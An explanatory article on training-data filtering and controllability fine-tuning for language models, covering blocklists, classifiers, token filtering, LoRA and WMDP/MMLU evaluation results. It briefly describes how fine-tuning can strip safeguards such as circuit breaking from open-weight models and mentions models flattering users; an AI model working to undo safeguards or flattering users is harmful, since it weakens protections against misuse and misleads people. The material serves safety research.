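# Fine-tuning for controllability and training-data curation as ways to keep AI models from learning unwanted behaviour

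## What fine-tuning and data curation can change in a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and it learns most of its abilities from the text its developer trains it on. It usually learns more from that text than the developer wanted. A corpus gathered from the web contains virology protocols and instructions for breaking into computers, and a model trained on a few thousand example conversations can learn to flatter users as well as do the intended task. Most safeguards are applied afterwards, when developers train the finished model to refuse or screen its inputs and outputs. Data curation and fine-tuning for controllability are used while the model is still learning. Developers remove or label material in the corpus, confine what the model learns from that material to a removable part of the network, or change the later training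 so that the model does not learn an unwanted trait or shows it only on request.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". The methods covered here are attempts to gain some control over what models learn.

### Training, stage by stage

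A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, so a network that can estimate the next token can also write: it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was, and that number is the loss. As *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes it, pretraining adjusts the parameters $\theta$ (the numbers inside the network, also called weights) to minimise

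$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(c,\,w) \in \mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(w \mid c)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, cut into $N$ pairs of a context $c$ (the text so far) and the token $w$ that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At one in a hundred it is 4.6. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in the data, so that a continuation which follows a given string nine times in ten would get a probability of 0.9. Nothing in the formula separates useful tokens from harmful ones.

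Pretraining is the first and largest application of this loss, to a very large and varied corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining came next, on 100 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final training, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than the final training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of "annealing-style phases", and some papers call the same stage "annealing".

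Fine-tuning is all the training that follows, and it uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. The loss has the same form as before, except that it counts only the tokens of the answer. The objective in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) sums $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the answer $y$ and takes the prompt $x$ as given. Leaving the prompt out of the loss becomes important when developers change the prompt on purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 went through both, with a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers in between. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the stages through midtraining and an extension to longer texts took about 47 days. Fine-tuning took about nine, partly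 because the team ran each fine-tuning stage several times to find good settings.

Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank two adjusts 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that ranks this low could suffice on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original model exactly. *LoRA Without Regret*, an experimental study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size and in reinforcement learning. It performs worse when the dataset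 is too large for the correction to absorb, and sometimes when each training step uses a large batch of examples, even if the dataset is small. Training fewer parameters helps developers, as well as anyone who wants to retrain a downloaded model on modest hardware.

How much each training stage contributes to a model's abilities is partly unsettled. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that many abilities arise in pretraining, and that the usual later stages mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try. An estimate by Thinking Machines supports this view. If each attempt at a problem yields about one bit of feedback, reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies 320,000 bits, which leaves very little room for new facts. But Ettinger and colleagues report that training on preference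 pairs improved their model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could achieve. The rule of thumb that pretraining supplies abilities and fine-tuning shapes how the model behaves therefore seems sound for factual knowledge but less reliable for skills.

### Capability, propensity and control

A capability is something a model can do or knows, whether or not it shows it by default. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. For example, a model with a propensity for flattery might tell a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. The flattery can hide the model's capability to find the plan's faults, which it will list if the user asks for harsh criticism.

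Data curation may affect a model's knowledge differently from its behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats, and the resulting ignorance was durable. Other groups had removed toxic and harmful text and got models that were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, whereas being toxic or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. This explanation is plausible, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

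Learning not to show an ability is different from never having learned it. Jain and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". *Deep Ignorance* demonstrates this by comparing its filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data and then given circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the internal activity set off by text on the unwanted subject. The two safeguards performed comparably under ordinary questioning. The team then trained both kinds of model further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without trying to teach them about biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

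A model's answers alone do not show whether it lacks a capability. A better test is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore the capability. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, since with enough data and computing power someone can teach a network almost anything.

Controllability is how reliably a developer or user can set which behaviours a model shows and in which contexts. A model's criticism is controllable, for example, if it is blunt on request and gentle otherwise, but not if the model flatters users regardless of instructions. Controlling a capability differs from removing it when the same knowledge has good and bad uses, because removal also denies the capability to people such as vaccine researchers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, propose that companies serve the public a model without hazardous knowledge and give approved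 professionals the unrestricted version. O'Brien and colleagues point to another arrangement, in which a filtered model can access a database of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users. Both arrangements require a company to control how users access the model.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can intervene at several points in the loss formula, the earliest of which is the corpus $\mathcal{D}$. Developers filter the data by removing documents or single tokens about the target domain, which is the knowledge or behaviour they don't want the model to have, while trying not to affect the retained domain, which is everything the model should keep. Filtering has to happen before the model trains on the material, and in practice only the organisation that pretrains a model can do it.

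A developer can choose which parameters learn from which text without changing the corpus. In ordinary training, every document can change the whole network. Gradient routing limits the updates from target-domain text to a chosen set of parameters, in the hope that deleting those parameters later will remove the model's knowledge of that domain. LoRA is a cruder version of the same idea that stores what the model learns in a fine-tuning run in a separate adapter, which the developer can remove.

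Developers can also change the context, which is $c$ in pretraining and the prompt $x$ in fine-tuning. Conditional training puts a label such as "good" or "bad" in front of each text, and the developer supplies the "good" label when the model is in use. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that requests the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and drops the instruction afterwards. The loss trains the model to produce an answer given its prompt, so if the prompt already asks for flattery, training on a flattering answer should do less to make the model flatter users in general. Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a pattern added directly to the network's internal activations.

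The last stage is further training on a separately chosen set of examples. Developers can select fine-tuning data for the traits it will pass on, but they have to select it carefully, because a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad bad behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They can also apply unlearning, which trains a finished model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. Training that follows any intervention can undo it. Removing a subject from the pretraining corpus achieves little if the midtraining data brings it back, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered both.

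### Users with prompts and users with weights

Success means different things depending on what the person on the other side can do. Most people reach a closed model through a company's website or programming interface and can only send it prompts. They may try to trick it, but the company can watch the traffic, block inputs and outputs, and replace the model when something goes wrong. Here it may be enough that a model reliably does not show a capability. (Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, which puts those customers somewhere in between.)

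Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and modify them. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer's filters and monitoring do not apply to them. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing safeguards against such tampering. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends on what its weights contain and how much effort it takes to restore what they lack.

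The second setting matters more as downloadable (open-weight) models approach the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

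Other measurements show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private, which suggests that public scores may somewhat overstate open models' abilities. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. None of these figures is specific to biology or hacking. Still, if a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, a reasonable guess is that people will be able to download a model with a similar skill within a year, and perhaps within a few months. A safeguard that works only on a company's servers will not cover the downloaded model.

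### The usual yardsticks: WMDP and MMLU

To tell whether an intervention worked, researchers need to test both whether the unwanted knowledge or behaviour is gone and whether the model's other abilities remain. For hazardous knowledge, they usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version that Li and colleagues published has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, WMDP uses proxy questions, which cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous kind. One of the milder biology questions is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and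 non-dividing cells.

Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They do not treat a high score as proof that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to reason from separate facts to a working plan. This caveat carries less weight now that models reason better. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Ettinger and colleagues list scores of 4.6% for Olmo 2 and 80.6% for Olmo 3.1, both with 32 billion parameters.

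MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% at the time, against an estimated 89.8% for human experts, and by late 2025 freely downloadable models of moderate size scored between 86% and 90%. MMLU is no longer very useful for ranking strong models, but it can still detect damage, since a drop after an intervention shows that the model lost useful knowledge along with the harmful. O'Brien and colleagues made this check more precise by scoring 53 subjects outside biology separately from high-school and college biology, the harmless subjects closest to the targeted knowledge and so most likely to suffer.

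Questions in both tests have four options, so a model without the relevant knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. On a set of 868 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a score of 27% is not evidence of knowledge. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because consistently avoiding the right answers requires some information about which they are.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP, without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest option. They therefore discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together. This version compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length. Because of such shortcuts,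 results on the unfiltered benchmark deserve some caution, but it remains in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a recent unlearning paper, reports accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions alongside accuracy on MMLU.

Neither test measures how a model tends to behave. A model can answer every question in both correctly and still flatter its users or refuse their requests for no reason. To measure traits like these, researchers have to count how often the behaviour appears across many prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training.

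## How unwanted material is found and removed from training data

A training-data filter scores each document, or each token, by how likely it is to belong to the target domain, and removes whatever scores above a threshold. To build one, developers define the target, collect labelled examples, train a scorer on them, set the threshold and decide what to do with the flagged text. The main difficulty is the size of the corpus. A filter that is right 99 times in 100 still makes millions of mistakes on hundreds of millions of documents, and much of the design work goes into deciding whether it should err towards removing harmless text or leaving unwanted text in.

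### Defining the target and finding examples

The definition of unwanted material has to be concrete enough to apply to a single document. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the WMDP benchmark, which comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous biology topics and 66,360 on general biology that can serve as counterexamples. The hazardous set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so a filter based on it may look more thorough on WMDP than it is on hazardous biology that the questions don't cover.

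Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They defined what counted as harmful in a written "constitution". Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, the closest subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

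All three definitions go by subject matter, but a developer wants to remove whatever text makes the model better at something dangerous. Rathi and Radford note that some passages on the subject add little to the dangerous capability, while some text that contains none of the forbidden knowledge still contributes to it.

The labelled examples should also resemble the corpus. Almost all the examples O'Brien's team had were scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. So the team had a small Llama model (one of Meta's open-weight models) rewrite every hazardous paper, and a sample of the harmless ones, in those three forms. A larger Llama model labelled about 75,000 real web documents. With counterexamples from fields such as law, physics and cybersecurity, the classifier's training set came to 198,184 documents.

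### A blocklist, then a classifier

The first stage of the O'Brien filter is a list of forbidden terms. The larger Llama went through 15,231 of the hazardous papers, extracted scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text, and then checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only the 6,178 terms for which hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled papers. Some are specific, such as "subgenus sarbecovirus", and others are general, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

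Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage. A newspaper report on Zika that mentions microcephaly and an inactivated vaccine would qualify. Looking up strings takes very little compute, and 91.58% of the 409.9 million pretraining documents passed without further review.

The second stage is ModernBERT-large, a language model built to classify text rather than write it, which the team fine-tuned on the labelled examples. It scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk's estimated probability exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of pretraining documents.

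The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags, about 34.5 million documents, or 8.42% of pretraining documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only about one in nine of these, so most were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They were surprised by how little the loss of harmless text hurt the model's other abilities, and came to think that removing too little is the more common concern.

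Removing documents also changes the size and composition of the corpus, so a filtered model could score lower because it had less data, or less science, rather than because the target text was missing. O'Brien's team repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same 550 billion training tokens. In one variant, they replaced documents removed from the midtraining data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Chen's team built the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that the filtered and unfiltered versions had the same number of examples.

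Running both stages over all the data added 0.83% to the compute used for training, and about half of that went on generating synthetic examples. The order of the stages keeps the added compute low. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, so having the 70-billion-parameter Llama read all 500 billion pretraining tokens would have taken about 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A fixed filter should add a smaller percentage to training compute as models grow, because the compute needed to score a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model that will train on it.

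### Precision, recall and a second stage

On a test set that included web documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.21% (the share of on-target documents it removed) and a precision of 44.02% (the share of removed documents that were on target). The precision figure does not apply to the real corpus. More than a third of the test documents were on target, presumably a far larger share than on the web, which would raise precision. But many of the harmless documents were hard cases that the team had collected because the blocklist flagged them, which would lower it.

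When unwanted documents are rare, even an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents and 0.1% of them, or 400,000, are unwanted. A filter with 95% recall catches 380,000 of these and misses 20,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes about 4 million of those. Fewer than one in eleven removed documents is then unwanted, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all documents correctly.

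Suppose a second classifier checks every document the first one flagged. At a strict threshold, it confirms 90% of the on-target documents and 5% of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it confirms 99% and 30%, respectively. The last column of the table gives the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is a common summary of precision $P$ and recall $R$.

| Filter | On-target documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
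|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 20,000 | 3,996,000 | 8.7% | 95.0% | 0.16 |
| With second stage, strict threshold | 58,000 | 199,800 | 63.1% | 85.5% | 0.73 |
| With second stage, lower threshold | 23,800 | 1,198,800 | 23.9% | 94.1% | 0.38 |

The second stage checks only the documents that the first stage flagged and can return some of them to the corpus, so it can lower recall but not raise it. The strict version has by far the highest F1, but it leaves nearly three times as many on-target documents in the corpus as the first stage alone. Someone trying to keep a model from learning about a weapon would probably prefer either of the other two filters. The first stage alone removes about 1% of the corpus, which is a small loss if O'Brien's experience is typical.

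### When the best classifier made a worse filter

Chen's team compared six kinds of classifier. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted to flag text that violated the constitution. The team also tried a second prompt that focused on a different aspect of CBRN. Two more classifiers used what the team calls holdout loss. They compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in CBRN text predicted a document, and flagged it if the specialised model did much better. The methods that needed the least compute were FastText, which uses only words and pairs of words, and a count of harmful named entities.

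The prompted Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. In principle, this should have combined the small model's low cost with Sonnet's better classification.

When Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the two-step filter did worse than the small model alone, slightly raising the models' CBRN scores instead of reducing them. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which they had measured F1. Because they started without labelled data, they had Sonnet write the test documents as answers to ordinary science questions and hazardous WMDP questions. Text that answers a hazardous question directly is probably much easier to recognise than the same knowledge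 scattered through a web page or a paper. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because the same model wrote and judged the test documents.

The team also suggests that harm in this field is too subtle to specify in a prompt, and that a model learns the boundary better from examples. Under either explanation, the second step would wrongly clear documents that the first had caught, which would account for the loss of recall in the table. Adding the named-entity count in parallel, so that either method could flag a document, did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents that the count would have caught.

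The team also read samples of the flagged text and found that they matched the intended target. This check can reveal false positives but not missed documents. They chose the filter and its threshold by comparing models trained on the filtered data, which is a far better test than F1 on synthetic documents but takes far more compute.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if the document is mostly harmless and only a few sentences concern the target domain. Keeping those sentences can matter because models learn from short passages. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, found that it had learned some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford cite this example, along with research that estimated how much individual training tokens influence a model's output and found large differences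 within a single document. They concluded that a filter should work on tokens.

The first obstacle is a lack of labels, since hardly any text has been annotated token by token. Rathi and Radford got their labels using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of components called latents. Only a few latents are active on any given token, and many respond to a recognisable topic. They used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. One Claude model described what each latent responds to, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded latents with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.

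They labelled a token as medical if it activated two or more of these latents to at least four standard deviations above the mean. They required two because a single latent with a vague description, such as one for general health information, might also respond to ordinary biochemistry. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical latent at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. They did this to capture whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the first two words are part of the medical instruction but aren't medical terms.

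Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would again take too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a smaller classifier on it. Whether "virus" refers to a disease or to malicious software can depend on words that come later, so the classifier uses a pair of small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. A pair with 61 million parameters each reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for the much larger ModernBERT-large, and the largest pair scored 0.894. Part of the advantage came from training the small models on text suited to the task, half of which was medical papers in the later versions.

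Flagged tokens can stay in the text or disappear from it. With loss masking they stay, but the model gets no training in predicting them. In the pretraining loss, each token's term gets a weight $m_i$, which is 0 if the token is flagged and 1 otherwise:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid c_i)$$

With masking alone, the flagged tokens remain in the context $c_i$ for the words that follow. This keeps the text coherent, but the model can learn something about a medical term from how it helps predict the ordinary words after it. Removal also masks the loss on each flagged token, but replaces the token with a placeholder. This keeps the term out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the sentences. Removal left the models with less medical knowledge than masking did.

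Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters by training models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When the two filters worsened a model's predictions of medical text equally, token filtering consistently worsened its predictions of biology papers less. This advantage should matter most where data is scarce, because a document filter discards a lot of harmless text to remove a few unwanted sentences.

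### Wrong labels and lower thresholds

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels were themselves noisy. To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped the classifier's decisions at random and trained models on the results. A small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective, but at higher error rates, further increases did little more harm.

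Random flips are a simplification, because real classifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of text. A filter that misses one document in twenty at random leaves a little material from across the whole subject. If the missed documents all concern a single technique, the model can learn that technique in full, even though the filter's recall is the same. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training against the target domain, lists missed subdomains and false positives among the questions its experiments leave open. Its filter removes 20% of the corpus and also selects the highest-scoring documents, with 5% of the corpus's tokens, for the counter-training, so classifier errors can harm both steps.

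A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all of the target domain along with much of the harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, because a larger model can learn the retained subjects from what is left. Their more aggressive filters did worsen performance in all areas at any given model size, so a developer with weak labels needs more computing power to make up the loss. O'Brien's threshold of 0.0105 also favours recall.

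Labels for training the classifier can also be cruder than the autoencoder's. Rathi and Radford had a Claude model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Filters trained on these labels were only marginally worse. In another test, a tiny model of 13 million parameters supplied the labels. A larger token classifier trained on them was more accurate than the model that supplied them, whereas a larger document classifier was less accurate. Token filtering therefore looks promising for subjects where good labels are hard to get. Gradient routing may need even fewer labels, since the network can in principle sort some of the unlabelled text itself.

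Both experiments used labelling models that were at least capable enough for the task, which was fairly simple. Rathi and Radford labelled data with models that had far more knowledge than the ones they were training, and a company training the most capable model yet will not have that advantage. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters.

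### What developers disclose about their filters

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma among others. Few of these developers describe their filtering in enough detail for anyone to judge it.

OpenAI has disclosed a little more than most developers about how it filtered training data, in documents on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The model card says OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper on how dangerous malicious fine-tuning could make gpt-oss, adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This is blunter than filtering because it also removes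 harmless biology. Neither document reports how much text the filters removed, how accurate they were, or what the model would have known without them.

The 2026 documents are no more informative about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 at least named the company's tools: its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, and safety classifiers, used together "to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering in its account of the training data, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. It also attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but doesn't explain what changed.

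Developers now also publish summaries of their training content for the European Union, on a standard form that includes a question about how they remove illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says its measures "may include" keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemma 4 family, mentions possible filtering of pornographic, violent and child-abuse material, but not of weapons-related knowledge. AIAL, an Irish research group that evaluates these summaries, gave Google's a C. Answers to a question about illegal content are unlikely to reveal much about biology filters, because most virology papers are legal.

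Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, is the newest large American open-weight model with a detailed report. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the corpus. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs, which suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for biological or chemical weapons, although such filters matter most in open-weight models.

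Companies have some reason not to publish a full blocklist, since an attacker could use it to find dangerous material. That reason hardly applies to the share of documents removed or the filter's recall on a test set. O'Brien's team released its filtering code, its models and a sample of its blocklist terms, which makes its experiments easier to trust. Openness also matters politically because filtering can be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that keyword filters can remove specific facts or historical events, while model-based filters can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence the models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. If a developer discloses only that it filtered "harmful content", outsiders cannot distinguish a narrow safety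 filter from a broader one.

Even with a full description of a filter, measuring its effect requires training a second model on the unfiltered data. O'Brien's team and Chen's team both did this, but the cost rises with model size. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, at 6.9 billion parameters, came under a computing contract worth $476,000. Models of biological sequences have the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its data, and later researchers improved some of its hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed with those genomes included in its original training data.

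## What models trained on filtered data can no longer do

In each experiment below, researchers compared models trained on filtered data with models trained the same way on unfiltered data. They tested the models "closed-book", meaning the models answered from memory, before anyone had tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training.

### Biology questions with and without the options

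O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount of training for their 6.9-billion-parameter models so that the unfiltered one would reach 50% on the biology part of WMDP and there would be knowledge for filtering to remove. They tried four combinations of the blocklist and the two-stage filter, which adds a classifier. In their results below, guessing would score 25% on the first two tests.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Fill-in biology | Multiple-choice biology | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
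|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 26.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 25.7% | 35.3% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 25.2% | 36.8% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The result is clearest on the fill-in questions, where the model never sees the options together. All four filtered models scored within sampling error of guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models lost 6 to 9 points but stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing. The differences among the four filters are too small to rank them confidently.

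Scores on general tests hardly changed. MMLU fell by up to 1.8 points, but the full test includes virology and medical genetics, so part of that drop is presumably intended. Some of the averages rose, mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. One filter raised the LAMBADA score by 7 points, but an unrelated round of training on exam questions raised it by 8 to 10, so the score is probably just unstable.

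### How much a model can score by guessing well

The multiple-choice scores could mean that the filtered models still know some of the biology, or that they are good at guessing. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and language models can do better than that. When O'Brien and colleagues showed Llama 3.3 70B only the options, it chose the right one 54.7% of the time. Two other models scored 51.4% and 50.1%. Llama's training data ended before WMDP came out, so it can't have memorised the answers.

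The multiple-choice column above uses the 868 questions left after the team dropped the 405 that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question. The 868 still include questions that only one or two of the models guessed. The published percentages imply that Llama would get 291 of the 868 (33.5%) right without seeing the questions, and the other two models would get 28.7% and 26.8%. The filtered models' scores of 34% to 37% are therefore compatible with very little knowledge of the subject. They don't prove ignorance, though, because Llama is ten times the size of the filtered models and probably a better guesser.

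A failed experiment by the same team also suggests that scores on the test depend on something besides knowledge. The team mixed deliberately false documents about biological threats into the midtraining data of filtered models, expecting the models to do worse, but on several of the tests, scores were more likely to rise. False documents should not teach a model true answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped the models exploit cues in the answer options.

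Lack of practice with exam-style questions doesn't explain why the filtered models scored worse on biology. The filter might have removed exam-style text, so the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10.

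### The arithmetic behind a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced performance on WMDP's questions about weapons by 33%. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model lost 33% of its accuracy above chance, or 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but dividing by a number as small as 8.7 makes the 33% imprecise. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy. If that is a standard error, the range within one standard error of the 33% loss is about 28% to 39%.

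By the same formula, the four O'Brien filters removed between 35% and 50% of the accuracy above chance on multiple-choice questions, not far from Chen's 33%. On fill-in questions they removed at least 84%. Question format can evidently change a filter's apparent effect more than the choice of filter does, and Chen's team reports only multiple-choice results for dangerous knowledge.

The team found no significant loss on prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. Stricter thresholds mainly hurt chemistry and biology. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. The main weakness of the experiment is that the unfiltered model, which the team describes only as medium-sized, scored just 8.7 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge for a filter to remove.

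### Medicine and the compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford tested their medical filters by training models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. All but the largest were too weak for medical exams, so the researchers compared sizes by measuring loss on medical papers, with biology papers and other academic writing as controls.

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute $C_f$ reaches a loss $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only $C_0(L)$ to reach the same loss. The slowdown is then

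$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_0(L)}$$

A slowdown of 10 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Because training compute in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, the token-filtered model was about as good on medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million.

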